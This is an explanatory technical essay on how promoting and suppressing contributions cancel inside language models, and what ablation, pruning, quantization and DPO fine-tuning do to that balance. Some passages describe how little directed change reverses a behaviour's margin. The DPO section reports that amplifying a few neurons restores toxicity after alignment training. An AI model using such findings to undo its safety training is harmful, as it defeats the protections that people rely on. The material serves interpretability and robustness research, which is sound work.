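If the example has just two contributions, +10 and −9, errors of 5% in each give the net a standard deviation of 0.05 × √(100 + 81) = 0.67. If the same totals come from about 1,000 contributions of size 0.019, roughly 526 promoters and 474 suppressors, the gross is still 19 and the net still about 1, but the standard deviation falls to 0.05 × 0.019 × √1,000 = 0.03.

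If the errors are normally distributed, the margin of the two-contribution sum changes sign about 7% of the time. The margin of the other sum is 33 standard deviations from zero, so its sign practically never changes. The errors would have to be larger than the contributions to reverse it 7% of the time.

The ratio alone therefore does not determine how fragile a sum is. The effective number of contributions, n = G²/Σkᵢ², also matters. It equals the actual number if all contributions are the same size, and it is lower if a few dominate. The formula for random errors then becomes

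SD(ΔN)/|N| = s · (G/|N|) / √n

With a cancellation ratio of 41 and an effective number of 5,000 components, independent errors of 5% in each contribution change the net by only about 3%. Oskin found the opposing contributions spread thinly over thousands of components, so ordinary predictions should tolerate independent errors well.

The same distinction applies to rounding. Johnson's upper limit grows in proportion to the number of terms, but the typical error grows only with the square root of that number, because the errors have different signs. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), a paper on tests of low-precision arithmetic on graphics processors, reports that the square-root rule fits observed errors far better. The rule requires that the errors average zero and that one error does not tend to push the next in a particular direction.

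That condition may fail inside a language model. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (El arar, Filip and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how errors pass through a network's layers. Each neuron's input is itself a sum, and the limit on the relative error in the neuron's output is proportional to both the condition number of that sum and the activation function's sensitivity to relative changes in its input. Oskin found much heavier cancellation in the sums that enter neurons than in the final sum, so a small error early in the network could become a 5% error in a later contribution. Many later components also take input from the same residual stream, so one early error can affect them all, and shared errors do not average out.

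### Changes that favor one side

Let P be the promoters' total and S the size of the suppressors' total. If a change takes away a fraction p of the promoters' total and a fraction q of the suppressors', the new net is

N′ = (1 − p)P − (1 − q)S

In the example, the margin changes sign when 10p − 9q is greater than 1. As in the refusal example, equal percentage losses on both sides leave the sign unchanged. If the promoters lose 5% and the other side loses nothing, the margin falls by half, regardless of how many promoters there are.

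| Change to the contributions | Two contributions | About 1,000 contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of up to 5%, worst case | Net changes by up to 0.95 | Net changes by up to 0.95 |
| Independent errors of 5% | Standard deviation of 0.67 | Standard deviation of 0.03 |
| Every promoter loses 5% | Net falls by 0.5 | Net falls by 0.5 |
| Every contribution loses 5% | Net falls by 0.05 | Net falls by 0.05 |

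For the sum with 1,000 contributions, the worst case is about √1,000, or 32, times the typical random change. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves a similar result for linear classifiers, which also decide by the sign of a weighted sum. A linear classifier with d inputs tolerates random noise about √d times as large as the smallest change that could reverse its decision. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) describes the same gap in image classifiers. Passing a test with random noise is therefore weak evidence that a behavior will survive a directed change.

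*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on 72 altered prompts that a language model failed. Moving the model's internal state halfway toward its state on the original prompt raised the margin of the correct answer by 2.153 and corrected 51.4% of the failures. Random changes of the same size raised the margin by 0.013 and corrected 2.8%. The experiment used a separate direction for each prompt, so it does not show that a single direction would work for all of them.

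Random changes to the weights can still be harmful. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) found that a random update as large as a fine-tuning update wrecks the model. Such an update may alter what every layer computes, so it could change the contributions by far more than 5%, and the errors may not be independent. A fair comparison between random and directed changes has to match how much they change the contributions as well as the weights.

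### When more cancellation means more reliability

So far the errors have been percentages of the contributions. If the noise instead has a fixed size, stability depends on the margin. A single contribution of +1 has a ratio of 1 and a margin of 1, while contributions of +40 and −30 have a ratio of 7 and a margin of 10. Noise that shifts the margin by 2 can reverse the first outcome but not the second, although the second involves more cancellation.

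Rubin, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Balanced Excitation and Inhibition are Required for High-Capacity, Noise-Robust Neuronal Selectivity*, found a case of this in a model of a brain cell. The cell fires if the weighted sum of its excitatory and inhibitory inputs exceeds a threshold. It has to respond to some input patterns but not to others, and there are two kinds of solution for a cell with N inputs:

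- With weights of about 1/N, total excitation and total inhibition are each about as large as the threshold. Patterns that should and should not make the cell fire then differ by only about 1/√N in the sum.
- With weights of about 1/√N, both totals are much larger than the threshold and nearly cancel. The difference between the patterns no longer shrinks as N grows.

Noise in the inputs passes through the weights, so it grows along with the difference between the patterns, and neither solution has an advantage. Noise that arises inside the cell does not depend on the weights, so it overwhelms the small difference in the first solution but can leave the larger difference in the second intact. Therefore, only the second solution, with its heavy cancellation, can withstand substantial amounts of both kinds of noise.

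Language models differ from this cell in many ways, but the result shows that heavy cancellation does not always make a decision fragile. Comparing the fragility of two behaviors requires their margins as well as their ratios.

### Suppressors that respond to the promoters

The calculations have also assumed that a suppressor's contribution stays the same when the promoters change. Suppose instead that the suppressor consists of a fixed part s₀ and a part that removes a fraction c of the promoters' total:

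S = s₀ + cP, so N = (1 − c)P − s₀

If s₀ is 9 and c is 0, suppression is independent. If s₀ is 0 and c is 0.9, it is fully coupled, as it approximately is for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. Both give a suppressor of −9 when the promoters total 10, but they respond differently to changes:

| Change | Net with independent suppression | Net with coupled suppression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Promoters fall from 10 to 9 | 0 | 0.9 |
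| Promoters fall to zero | −9 | 0 |
| Suppressor becomes 5% weaker | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Suppressor becomes 12% stronger | −0.08 | −0.08 |

Coupling protects the margin from damage to the promoters but not from changes to the suppressor. Weakening the coupled suppressor by 5% reduces c from 0.9 to 0.855 and raises the net from 1 to 1.45, the same increase as with an independent suppressor.

Coupling also only partly reduces the effect of random errors. In the two-contribution sum, a 5% error in the promoter shifts the net by 0.05 instead of 0.5, but a 5% error in the suppressor still shifts it by 0.45. The standard deviation of the net falls from 0.67 to 0.45.

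The gross-to-net ratio does not distinguish the two kinds of suppression. It is 19 for both before the change. After the promoters fall to 9, it is still 19 for the coupled pair (17.1/0.9). When the promoter is damaged, a fully coupled pair behaves like a single contribution of +1.

The suppressor can only respond to a change it receives. If the damaged promoter is above the suppressor in the network, or if the damage affects the suppressor's ability to read the promoter's signal, the suppressor's contribution may stay at −9, in which case the protection disappears.

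### Measuring the coupling

An experimenter can tell coupled from independent suppression by varying the promoter and watching the suppressor. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu did this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the claimed fact and had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied these neurons' activity along a scale λ, where 1 is the normal activity, −1 is the activity on the partner statement and 0 is halfway between.

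They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict, by patching its activity with the value from the partner statement. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the part that does not depend on the promoter's signal, and the slope γ is the coupling. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight. If the promoter in the example contributes 10λ, a fully coupled suppressor contributes −9λ and an independent one contributes −9 at every λ. In the normal run, λ is 1 and both contribute −9, so we can't tell them apart from that run alone. At λ = 0.9, the net contribution is 0.9 with the coupled suppressor and 0 with the independent one.

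Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at two others, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. The researchers chose units that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the sample is not representative. The study covers only one task and the coupling to only one or two neurons per model, so a suppressor with a slope of zero might still respond to other promoters.

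Ablation is a poor substitute for this measurement because it doesn't control how much of the signal changes. Suppose a neuron's activity is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the activity to zero moves it to λ = −4, far beyond the false statement's λ = −1. A coupled suppressor's contribution may then change sign, which would look as if the model had activated a backup.

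Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate damage from the response to it with an exact equation:

H = D − R − B − F

H is the fall in the margin, D is the direct contribution that the damaged components lose, and R is the reduction in suppression. B is the net change in all other components' contributions, and F is the effect of the final normalization. When the promoters in the example fall from 10 to 9, D is 1. The margin then falls by 1 if suppression is independent (R is 0) and by 0.1 if it is coupled (R is 0.9).

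On the naming task in GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest heads that retrieve the right name reduced suppression from 0.41 logits to 0.09. Suppression was therefore strongly coupled to retrieval, but it was originally only about 9% of the margin. Other components also contributed more after the removal, which offset another 0.51 logits of the loss, so a small fall in the margin does not by itself show that suppression is coupled to retrieval.

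### Predictions for damage, removal and fine-tuning

Random damage should rarely reverse a margin built from many small contributions, even if the ratio is high. For example, removing half the components at random from the 1,000-contribution sum leaves an average net of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the sign changes about 5% of the time. With only two contributions, removing one at random reverses the outcome half the time. These figures assume that the other contributions stay fixed. Researchers can test the prediction by repeating the damage with different random seeds and comparing the average change in the margin with the spread of the changes. Removing half the components should reduce the margin by about half on average, and a much larger average change suggests that the damage favors one side or disrupts the computation more broadly.

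Targeted removal should be far more effective than random removal. In the 1,000-contribution sum, removing 53 promoters brings the margin to zero if suppression is independent, while removing 53 components at random lowers it by about 0.05. With two contributions, removing the one promoter is enough to eliminate the margin. If suppression is fully coupled, removing any 53 promoters from the larger sum leaves a margin of about 0.9. Measuring the suppressors' contributions before and after the removal would show which prediction applies. Removing suppressors should raise the margin in both cases.

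Fine-tuning against a behavior changes many components in the direction that lowers the behavior's margin. In the example, the outcome reverses if training weakens every promoter and strengthens every suppressor by just over 5.3%. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task doesn't select for changes that lower the margin, so its effect should be closer to that of random errors unless it happens to weaken one side. Even training aimed at a behavior may change many components in the wrong direction. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), preference training moved 52% to 58% of neurons toward less toxicity and the rest toward more.

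A cancelling sum is not clearly easier to reverse than a single contribution of +1. Each component needs a smaller percentage change, but many more components may have to change. If the total change is the square root of the sum of the squared fractional changes, reversing the two-contribution sum requires a total just over 0.07, compared with just over 1 for the single contribution and about 1.7 for the 1,000-contribution sum. By this measure, the 1,000-contribution sum is the hardest to reverse, although no component has to change by much more than 5%.

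The appropriate measure depends on how fine-tuning distributes its changes. An experiment could compare behaviors with equal margins but different ratios and effective numbers, and record how much training it takes to reverse each. It should also record p and q, the fractions lost by the promoters and the suppressors, and include a control in which the contributions change by the same amounts but with random signs. If the trained model's margin changes much more than the control's, the changes match the signs of the contributions. If both margins change by about the same amount, the direction of training has no advantage over random change.

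## What ablation, pruning and quantization do to opposing parts

Removing part of a language model often lowers a score by less than that part was contributing. Rushing and Nanda call the difference self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as

self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect

where Δlogit is the change in the token's logit and Δdirect is the change in the ablated component's own contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

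### Where self-repair comes from

Some self-repair occurs because ablation removes the output that a suppressing component responds to, so the suppression stops too, without any other component taking over the lost work. This happens, for example, when the erasing heads in GELU-4L lose the output that they normally erase.

In other cases, another component does take over. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer then often contributed more to the answer, and the late feedforward layers, which had been lowering the logit of the model's top choice, lowered it less. These responses were strongest when the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

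The mix of the two responses depended on which layer was ablated. When McGrath and colleagues ablated early layers, the self-repair came largely from later attention layers. When they ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from feedforward layers that subtracted less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the only reason that models develop self-repair.

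Both responses also occur in GPT-2 small's naming task. When Wang and colleagues removed the three main name movers, the margin of "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%. Backup name movers added more to the margin, the negative name movers subtracted less, and head 10.7 began adding to it. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the repair to the two negative name movers, whose suppression is coupled to the name movers' copying. After the removal, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it.

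The final normalization contributes as well, because removing a head usually makes the divisor smaller. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and nothing else changes, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δdirect

Suppose a logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 to it, and the divisor ratio is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they consider this figure rough. The effect is weaker on a small logit margin, because the first term is then 2% of the margin, or 0.02 for a margin of 1.

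Self-repair is too irregular to correct for with a fixed percentage. Rushing and Nanda found that it was usually incomplete across a million tokens of ordinary text in Pythia-1B. For the same head, it could be almost absent on one token and larger than what the ablation had removed on another. The neurons responsible also varied by token. When they ablated one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that repaired most on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

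Suppression that adjusts to its target also occurs in the normal operation of many newer models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the outputs of adjacent layers partly oppose each other in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. To test whether the later layer was responding to the earlier one, they scaled the earlier layer's output by factors from zero to two before passing it to the later layer. The later layer's opposition changed almost in proportion to the scaling.

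Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so GPT-2 results may understate how common coupled suppression is in newer models. But they compared the directions of whole layer outputs, which doesn't show how much of the opposition affects any particular margin.

### Accounting for damage in GPT-2 XL

Gupta and colleagues measure these responses together, using the equation H = D − R − B − F. H is the harm (the fall in the margin), and D is the deficit (the contribution that the damaged heads lose). R is suppression release, B is the backup response, and F is normalization, defined as whatever the other terms leave over. This definition means the equation always balances, so the useful information is in the sizes of the terms.

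In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. About 0.14 of this came from normalization, and the rest from the suppression release and backup response described earlier. With twenty or more heads removed, the backup response was at least twice as large as the release. Most of the suppression was already gone by then, so little was left to release. Even after the largest removals, the average margin stayed positive, although subtracting the lost contributions alone would have made it negative.

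In a further experiment on Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output from the input to selected later heads, but left it in place everywhere else. The suppressors subtracted less, so they depend directly on the retrieved signal. The backup heads' contributions barely changed or fell slightly. These heads seem to respond to wider changes that occur when the retrieval heads are missing from the whole network.

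### Quantizing the promoters

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the original weights must be rounded. Unlike ablation, quantization leaves every component running.

Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of the top retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits. Rounding ten heads reduced their direct contribution by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54 because the rest of the model and the normalization offset the other 1.16 logits, or 68% of the loss. Measuring only the output would therefore have underestimated the damage to these heads by a factor of three.

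This test was deliberately harsh. The researchers stretched the range of the rounding grid, which made the rounding errors larger than a normal quantizer's, and left the suppressors at full precision. An ordinary quantizer rounds the weights on both sides, so it could also weaken the suppressors or change how they respond to the promoters.

### Does the buffer shrink as models grow?

The same damage did more harm in larger models. After a deficit of 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M's margin recovered to 0.05 logits above where it started, while Pythia-12B's remained about 0.38 logits below. The suppressors had been subtracting 1.1 logits in the smaller model, about 25% of its margin, compared with 0.2 logits, or 5%, in the larger one. The opposing contributions therefore acted as a buffer, which was smaller in the larger model.

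The models in between complicate this account. In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues set the damage to about 0.8 logits in each of six Pythia models. They then repeated it while holding the main backup heads at their normal output, and again while holding the suppressors at theirs as well. All figures are in logits, and negative harm means that the margin rose:

| Model | Deficit | Suppression release | Response of other attention heads | Harm | Harm with backup held | Harm with both held |
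|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models recovered fully, but more than half of the deficit remained in the three larger ones. Suppression release explained most of the recovery only at 410M. At 1B and 1.4B, other attention heads produced nearly all of the recovery, and their response was most of what disappeared at 2.8B.

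The 1B model also shows that a release near zero doesn't mean the suppressors can't respond. Holding its one main backup head fixed hardly changed the harm, but holding the suppressors fixed as well raised the harm from −0.13 to 0.82. The backup head probably restores the signal that the suppressors respond to, so they keep subtracting. When the backup head is held fixed, they probably stop subtracting, which preserves the margin.

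Cancellation may also occur within the repair. In the 12B model, the other attention heads' responses added up to only 0.07 logits, but preventing 34 of those heads from responding increased the harm by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful responses partly cancel, but they haven't tested this. The increase also includes any effects of the missing responses on later components.

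It is unclear why larger models would suppress the answer less. Gupta and colleagues applied the model's final step to the residual stream after each layer to see what the model would predict there. In the four smaller models, the margin of "Mary" over "John" rose above its final value and then fell, while in the two largest it peaked at the end. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot and need later suppression to correct it. The overshoot disappeared when they compared "Mary" with the average of all other tokens, so it may have more to do with "John" than with confidence in "Mary".

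The evidence for a shrinking buffer has other limits:

- It comes from one task with templated sentences. At 12B, the harm of 0.38 logits is also only 9% of the margin, so the model would usually still choose the right name.
- The researchers counted two suppressing heads in every model, and a larger model may spread suppression over more. Any release from those would count as backup. This affects how much of the repair counts as release, but not the finding that larger models repair less in total.
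- The compression was simulated. The researchers rounded the weights and then ran the model at full precision, and they excluded the suppressors from both quantization and pruning.

With better calibration, the share of the quantization deficit that reached the output rose from 0.55 at 410M to 0.91 at 12B. In the OPT models, it rose from 0.41 at 125M to 0.98 at 6.7B. The researchers also pruned half of the attention heads. Repair again fell with model size when they chose sets that included many of the important retrieval heads, but it showed no steady trend when they chose the heads at random.

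### A reversed margin with every head in place

Damage elsewhere in a model can make components that normally promote the right answer work against it. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 small in twelve ways. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of its attention heads or feedforward neurons, chosen at random or by weight size, and did not retrain the model. They tested each version on 300 sentences from the naming task.

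Pruning 30% of the neurons by weight size had the most striking effect. The average margin went from 2.94 to −2.48, and the share of sentences in which the right name scored higher fell from 94.8% to 17.7%. All 26 heads of the naming circuit still had their original weights. The contributions below come from the paper's figures, with the last-but-one row calculated as the remainder:

| Part of the model | Before pruning | After pruning | Change |
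|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +3.58 | −1.10 | −4.68 |
| Backup name movers | +0.43 | −0.51 | −0.94 |
| S-inhibition heads | +0.38 | +0.08 | −0.30 |
| Negative name movers | −2.09 | +0.48 | +2.58 |
| Everything else | +0.65 | −1.42 | −2.07 |
| Margin | 2.94 | −2.48 | −5.42 |

The name movers still copied a name, but the wrong one. Head 9.6 now gave 65% of its attention to "John" and 5% to "Mary", and head 9.9 gave 60% to "John" and 12% to "Mary". Feedforward neurons help build the information that determines where these heads attend. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that pruning corrupted this information, so the heads that had promoted "Mary" most began promoting "John".

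Losing a suppressor at the output can't explain the reversal. The negative name movers had been lowering "Mary", so losing them would have raised the margin. Their contribution shifted in favor of "Mary", offsetting about half of the 4.68 logits lost through the name movers. This probably happened because they suppress whatever name the model is about to copy, and that name was now "John". A positive contribution favors the right name under Faumi and Sumanathilaka's sign convention, although they describe this change as a further harm.

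Pruning did severely disrupt an indirect kind of suppression. The S-inhibition heads normally steer the name movers away from "John". After pruning, these heads were still present, but their output no longer had its normal effect on the name movers.

Pruning more neurons weakened the reversal. The margin was −1.32 with half of them removed and −0.69 with 70% removed, as the signals for both names faded. When half of the heads were pruned by weight size instead, the four groups of heads in the table contributed nothing, and the model scored the right name higher 46% of the time, close to chance.

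Random pruning didn't preserve the margin either. Removing half of the neurons at random reduced it from 2.94 to −0.50. If the remaining contributions had stayed fixed, removing half of all components at random would have cut the margin by about half on average. The much larger fall suggests that pruning changed what the surviving components computed, so adding up fixed contributions doesn't reliably predict the effect of damage this severe. The experiment used a single random seed, so it didn't measure how much the result varies between random selections.

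The model with the reversed margin was also badly damaged overall. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 11.5 to 74.6 on a set of short stories. Pruning 30% of the heads at random raised perplexity to 140.1 but reversed the margin only to −0.71. Judged by perplexity, the more strongly reversed model would therefore seem less damaged.

On a second task, the model had to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The same neuron pruning lowered the margin from 2.86 to −0.58, and the pruned model was right only 0.2% of the time. Feedforward layers make the largest direct contributions on this task, so here the pruning may have removed the promoters themselves instead of redirecting intact heads.

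### Did the study remove small or large neurons?

The paper contradicts itself on which neurons the researchers removed. According to its method description, they scored each neuron by the size of its input weights and removed the lowest-scoring ones. But the paper later attributes the greater damage from selecting neurons by size, compared with random selection, to the removal of the largest neurons. The reported results don't show which account is correct.

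The measured reversal holds whether the researchers removed small neurons or large ones. If they removed small ones, the result is strong evidence that weight size is a bad guide to importance. If they removed large ones, they did the opposite of ordinary magnitude pruning, and we can learn little from the result about the method people use in practice.

The comparison with random pruning has another problem. Pruning by size ranked neurons across the whole model, so it could have emptied some layers while sparing others, whereas random pruning removed the same share from every layer. This may have happened at an early layer, where a separate network, trained on the intact model, was used to reconstruct the pruned model's internal state. The network's error there was over 350 times the normal level after pruning by size, but less than twice the normal level after random pruning. Some of the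 damage may therefore reflect the neurons' location rather than their size.

### Why scores for single parts miss joint importance

The simplest pruning rule removes the smallest weights, but a network can do the same computation with small or large weights. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged.

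Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, applied random rescalings of this kind to the units in one layer of image classifiers and used weight size to choose half of them to keep, both before and after the rescaling. The two sets had an overlap of about 0.36, compared with about 0.33 expected for two random choices. The rescaling did not change the networks' function, so the weight-size rule depended on an arbitrary choice of scale.

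*Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes a popular alternative called Wanda, which multiplies the size of a weight by the typical size of its input:

score = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

This score accounts for unusually large inputs. It also solves the scale problem for the weight's input, because making an input ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller leaves the score unchanged. But it still rates each weight separately and ignores its sign, so it doesn't show whether two weights cancel.

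The original example, with contributions of +6, +4, −5 and −4, shows why this matters. Suppose that the cost of pruning is the square of the change in the margin. Removing two components with contributions a and b then costs

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

Scores for single parts include a² and b² but leave out 2ab. For the +4 and the −4, the scores add up to 16 + 16 = 32, although removing both parts leaves the margin unchanged. For the −5 and the −4, they add up to 25 + 16 = 41, but the actual squared change is 81, because the margin rises from 1 to 10. Adding single-part scores therefore overestimates the effect of removing parts from both sides and underestimates the effect of removing parts from one side.

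These missing interaction terms can be large. In one layer of an image classifier, Asiaee measured how much the effect of changing one unit depends on changes to others. The terms for pairs of units had a ratio of 0.849 on this measure, so treating the units as independent would have missed important interactions.

Self-repair causes a different error. If a backup head can replace a name mover, removing the name mover alone does little harm, and removing the backup alone may do even less. A method that tests one head at a time could therefore remove both. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) protects each head's weights according to an importance factor from about 1 to 10, based on the head's measured effect. A name mover with a good backup would get a low factor even though the model depends on the pair.

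Signed scores can also be inaccurate when many weights are removed at once. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a method for pruning weights that contribute to a behavior while protecting those needed for other tasks. The method keeps the sign of each weight's estimated effect on the behavior, so it can target one side of a sum. However, it removes all the selected weights together without recalculating their scores. If a suppressor responds to the removed weights, the behavior may change much less than the scores predict.

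### Recalculating and adjusting what remains

One solution is to update the scores after every removal. *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) removes one unit at a time, always the one that adds least to the total error given what is already gone. In the four-part example, removing the +4 first adds 16 to the error. Removing the −4 next lowers the error by 16, because it restores the original margin. The method would therefore remove the −4 right after the +4, so it tends to keep the two sides in balance.

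This approach can still miss a good pair to remove. If +6 and −6 cancel exactly, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing either one first adds a squared error of 36. A method that evaluates only one removal at a time will therefore choose almost any other part.

Other methods adjust the weights that remain. *Deep Language Geometry* (2025) describes the usual goal, which is to keep a layer's output close to the original on sample text:

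error = ‖WX − ŴX‖²

SparseGPT, a common method for pruning large models, changes the surviving weights to reduce the error in each layer's output, ‖WX − ŴX‖², where W holds the original weights, Ŵ the pruned weights and X the layer's inputs.

The adjustment works best when opposing inputs rise and fall together. Suppose that a neuron computes 6x₁ − 5x₂ and that pruning removes the −5. If the two inputs are always equal, changing the 6 to 1 restores the output exactly. More generally, if the inputs average zero, have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of ρ, the best new weight is 6 − 5ρ and the remaining error is

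25(1 − ρ²)

A cancelling sum is hard to repair even when an adjustment removes most of the error. With a correlation of 0.9, the adjustment reduces the error from 25 to 4.75. But the original output has a variance of only 7, because the contributions mostly cancel, so the remaining error is still about two thirds as large as the signal.

Constant contributions are easier to preserve. If a unit always outputs about c, a pruning method can remove it and add c times its output weights to the next layer's bias, a fixed term added on every input. This leaves the balance intact. The correction should help most in models like Oskin's baseline, where constants made up most of the mass on both sides, and less in Gemma-3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B.

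Asiaee tested replacements of this kind. Choosing each constant separately ignored the interactions between units, and refitting the constants together reduced the worst errors. Recalculating the scores during pruning helped a little more. The test swapped internal values between inputs and checked whether the pruned and original networks then gave the same answer. With half of an image classifier's units removed, recalculating the scores raised agreement from 58% to 61%.

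A more flexible adjustment can do worse. Asiaee also replaced each removed unit in the last block of an image transformer with a weighted combination of the remaining units. Accuracy fell from 84.6% to between 2.6% and 4.4%, while several simpler methods, including random pruning, stayed above 83%. After ten rounds of fine-tuning, every method was within 0.7 percentage points of the original accuracy, so high accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't show that a method identified which parts mattered.

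Pruning to match each layer's normal output also does little to preserve backups. A backup head may contribute almost nothing until another head fails, so removing it barely changes the output on sample text. The pruned model could pass its tests and then lose much more performance than the original when quantized. Researchers could test this with Gupta and colleagues' accounting by applying the same damage to a model before and after pruning and comparing how much of the deficit reaches the output.

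## What fine-tuning does to opposing contributions

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights by training on new examples, without removing any parts as pruning does. A single run can therefore weaken some promoters and strengthen some suppressors, while changing others in the opposite direction. Researchers have studied this most closely in models trained by direct preference optimization (DPO) to produce less toxic text, meaning fewer insults, obscenities and slurs.

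### Direct preference optimization

DPO trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair it reduces

loss = −log σ(β(r₊ − r₋)), with r = log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability of continuation y under the model in training, and π₀(y) is its probability under the original model. r₊ is the value of r for the preferred continuation, and r₋ is the value for the rejected one. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, 0.1 in the toxicity experiments below. At the start of training, both r values are zero, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred continuation and halves that of the rejected one, r₊ − r₋ is log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.63 with β = 0.1.

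The loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so it doesn't penalize components for moving in opposite directions as long as that difference grows.

### Steering around toxic neurons

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied DPO in GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters). They trained a probe, a direction in the model's final internal state that separates toxic from non-toxic comments with 94% accuracy. They found neurons whose output vectors point along the probe, and the strongest of these raise the logits of swear words. DPO lowered the average toxicity of the model's text on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, as scored by an automatic rater, and raised perplexity on ordinary text only from 21.7 to 23.3.

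DPO hardly changed the weights, and every set, including those of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original (1 means the same direction). But the toxic neurons were less active, because the state that reached them had shifted away from the region that activates them. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset and trace it to many neurons in earlier layers. On any given prompt, most neurons in GPT-2 have negative inputs, which make their activations slightly negative. DPO moved these neurons' output vectors in the direction opposite to the offset. Multiplying by a negative activation reversed that change, so each neuron added a small push away from the toxic region. The S-inhibition heads in the naming task suppress "John" in a similar way, by changing what later components respond to.

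Since the toxic neurons were still intact, Lee and colleagues expected toxicity to be easy to restore. When they made seven of these neurons respond much more strongly, toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and perplexity did not get worse. They conclude that DPO bypassed the ability to write toxic text rather than removing it.

The experiment supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that DPO worked mainly by reducing the activations of the toxic neurons. The experiment made the seven neurons far more responsive than they had been before DPO, and their added promotion of toxicity could outweigh a reduction that DPO had achieved in some other way.

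### Small shifts in both directions

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Toxic Neurons*, tested the toxic-neuron explanation with activation patching. In the original GPT-2 Medium, they set 128 toxic neurons to the average activity they have after DPO and left the other neurons free. Toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.404, a fifth of the reduction DPO achieves. The 2025 revision, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, adds Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, and uses a different automatic rater and the 256 most toxic neurons in each model. Those neurons accounted for 23.9% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma.

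To find the rest, they calculated how much each neuron's contribution to toxicity had changed:

Δᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ − mᵢ′vᵢ′) · W/‖W‖

W is the probe, m is the neuron's average activity, v is its output vector, and the primes mark values after DPO. A positive Δ means the neuron contributes less toxicity after DPO. The calculation is direct logit attribution with a toxicity direction in place of a token, and it has the same limits.

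Only a small majority of neurons contributed less toxicity after DPO: 58% in GPT-2 Medium, 53% in Llama and 52% in the other two. The rest contributed more. The shifts in activity were mostly small, averaging from 0.66% in Llama to 16.7% in Mistral. Across all neurons, the shift barely correlated with how closely the neuron's output vector matches the probe (0.001 to 0.004), and Yang and colleagues describe the shifts as "largely random". DPO's effect on toxicity is therefore the small net result of many changes that mostly offset each other.

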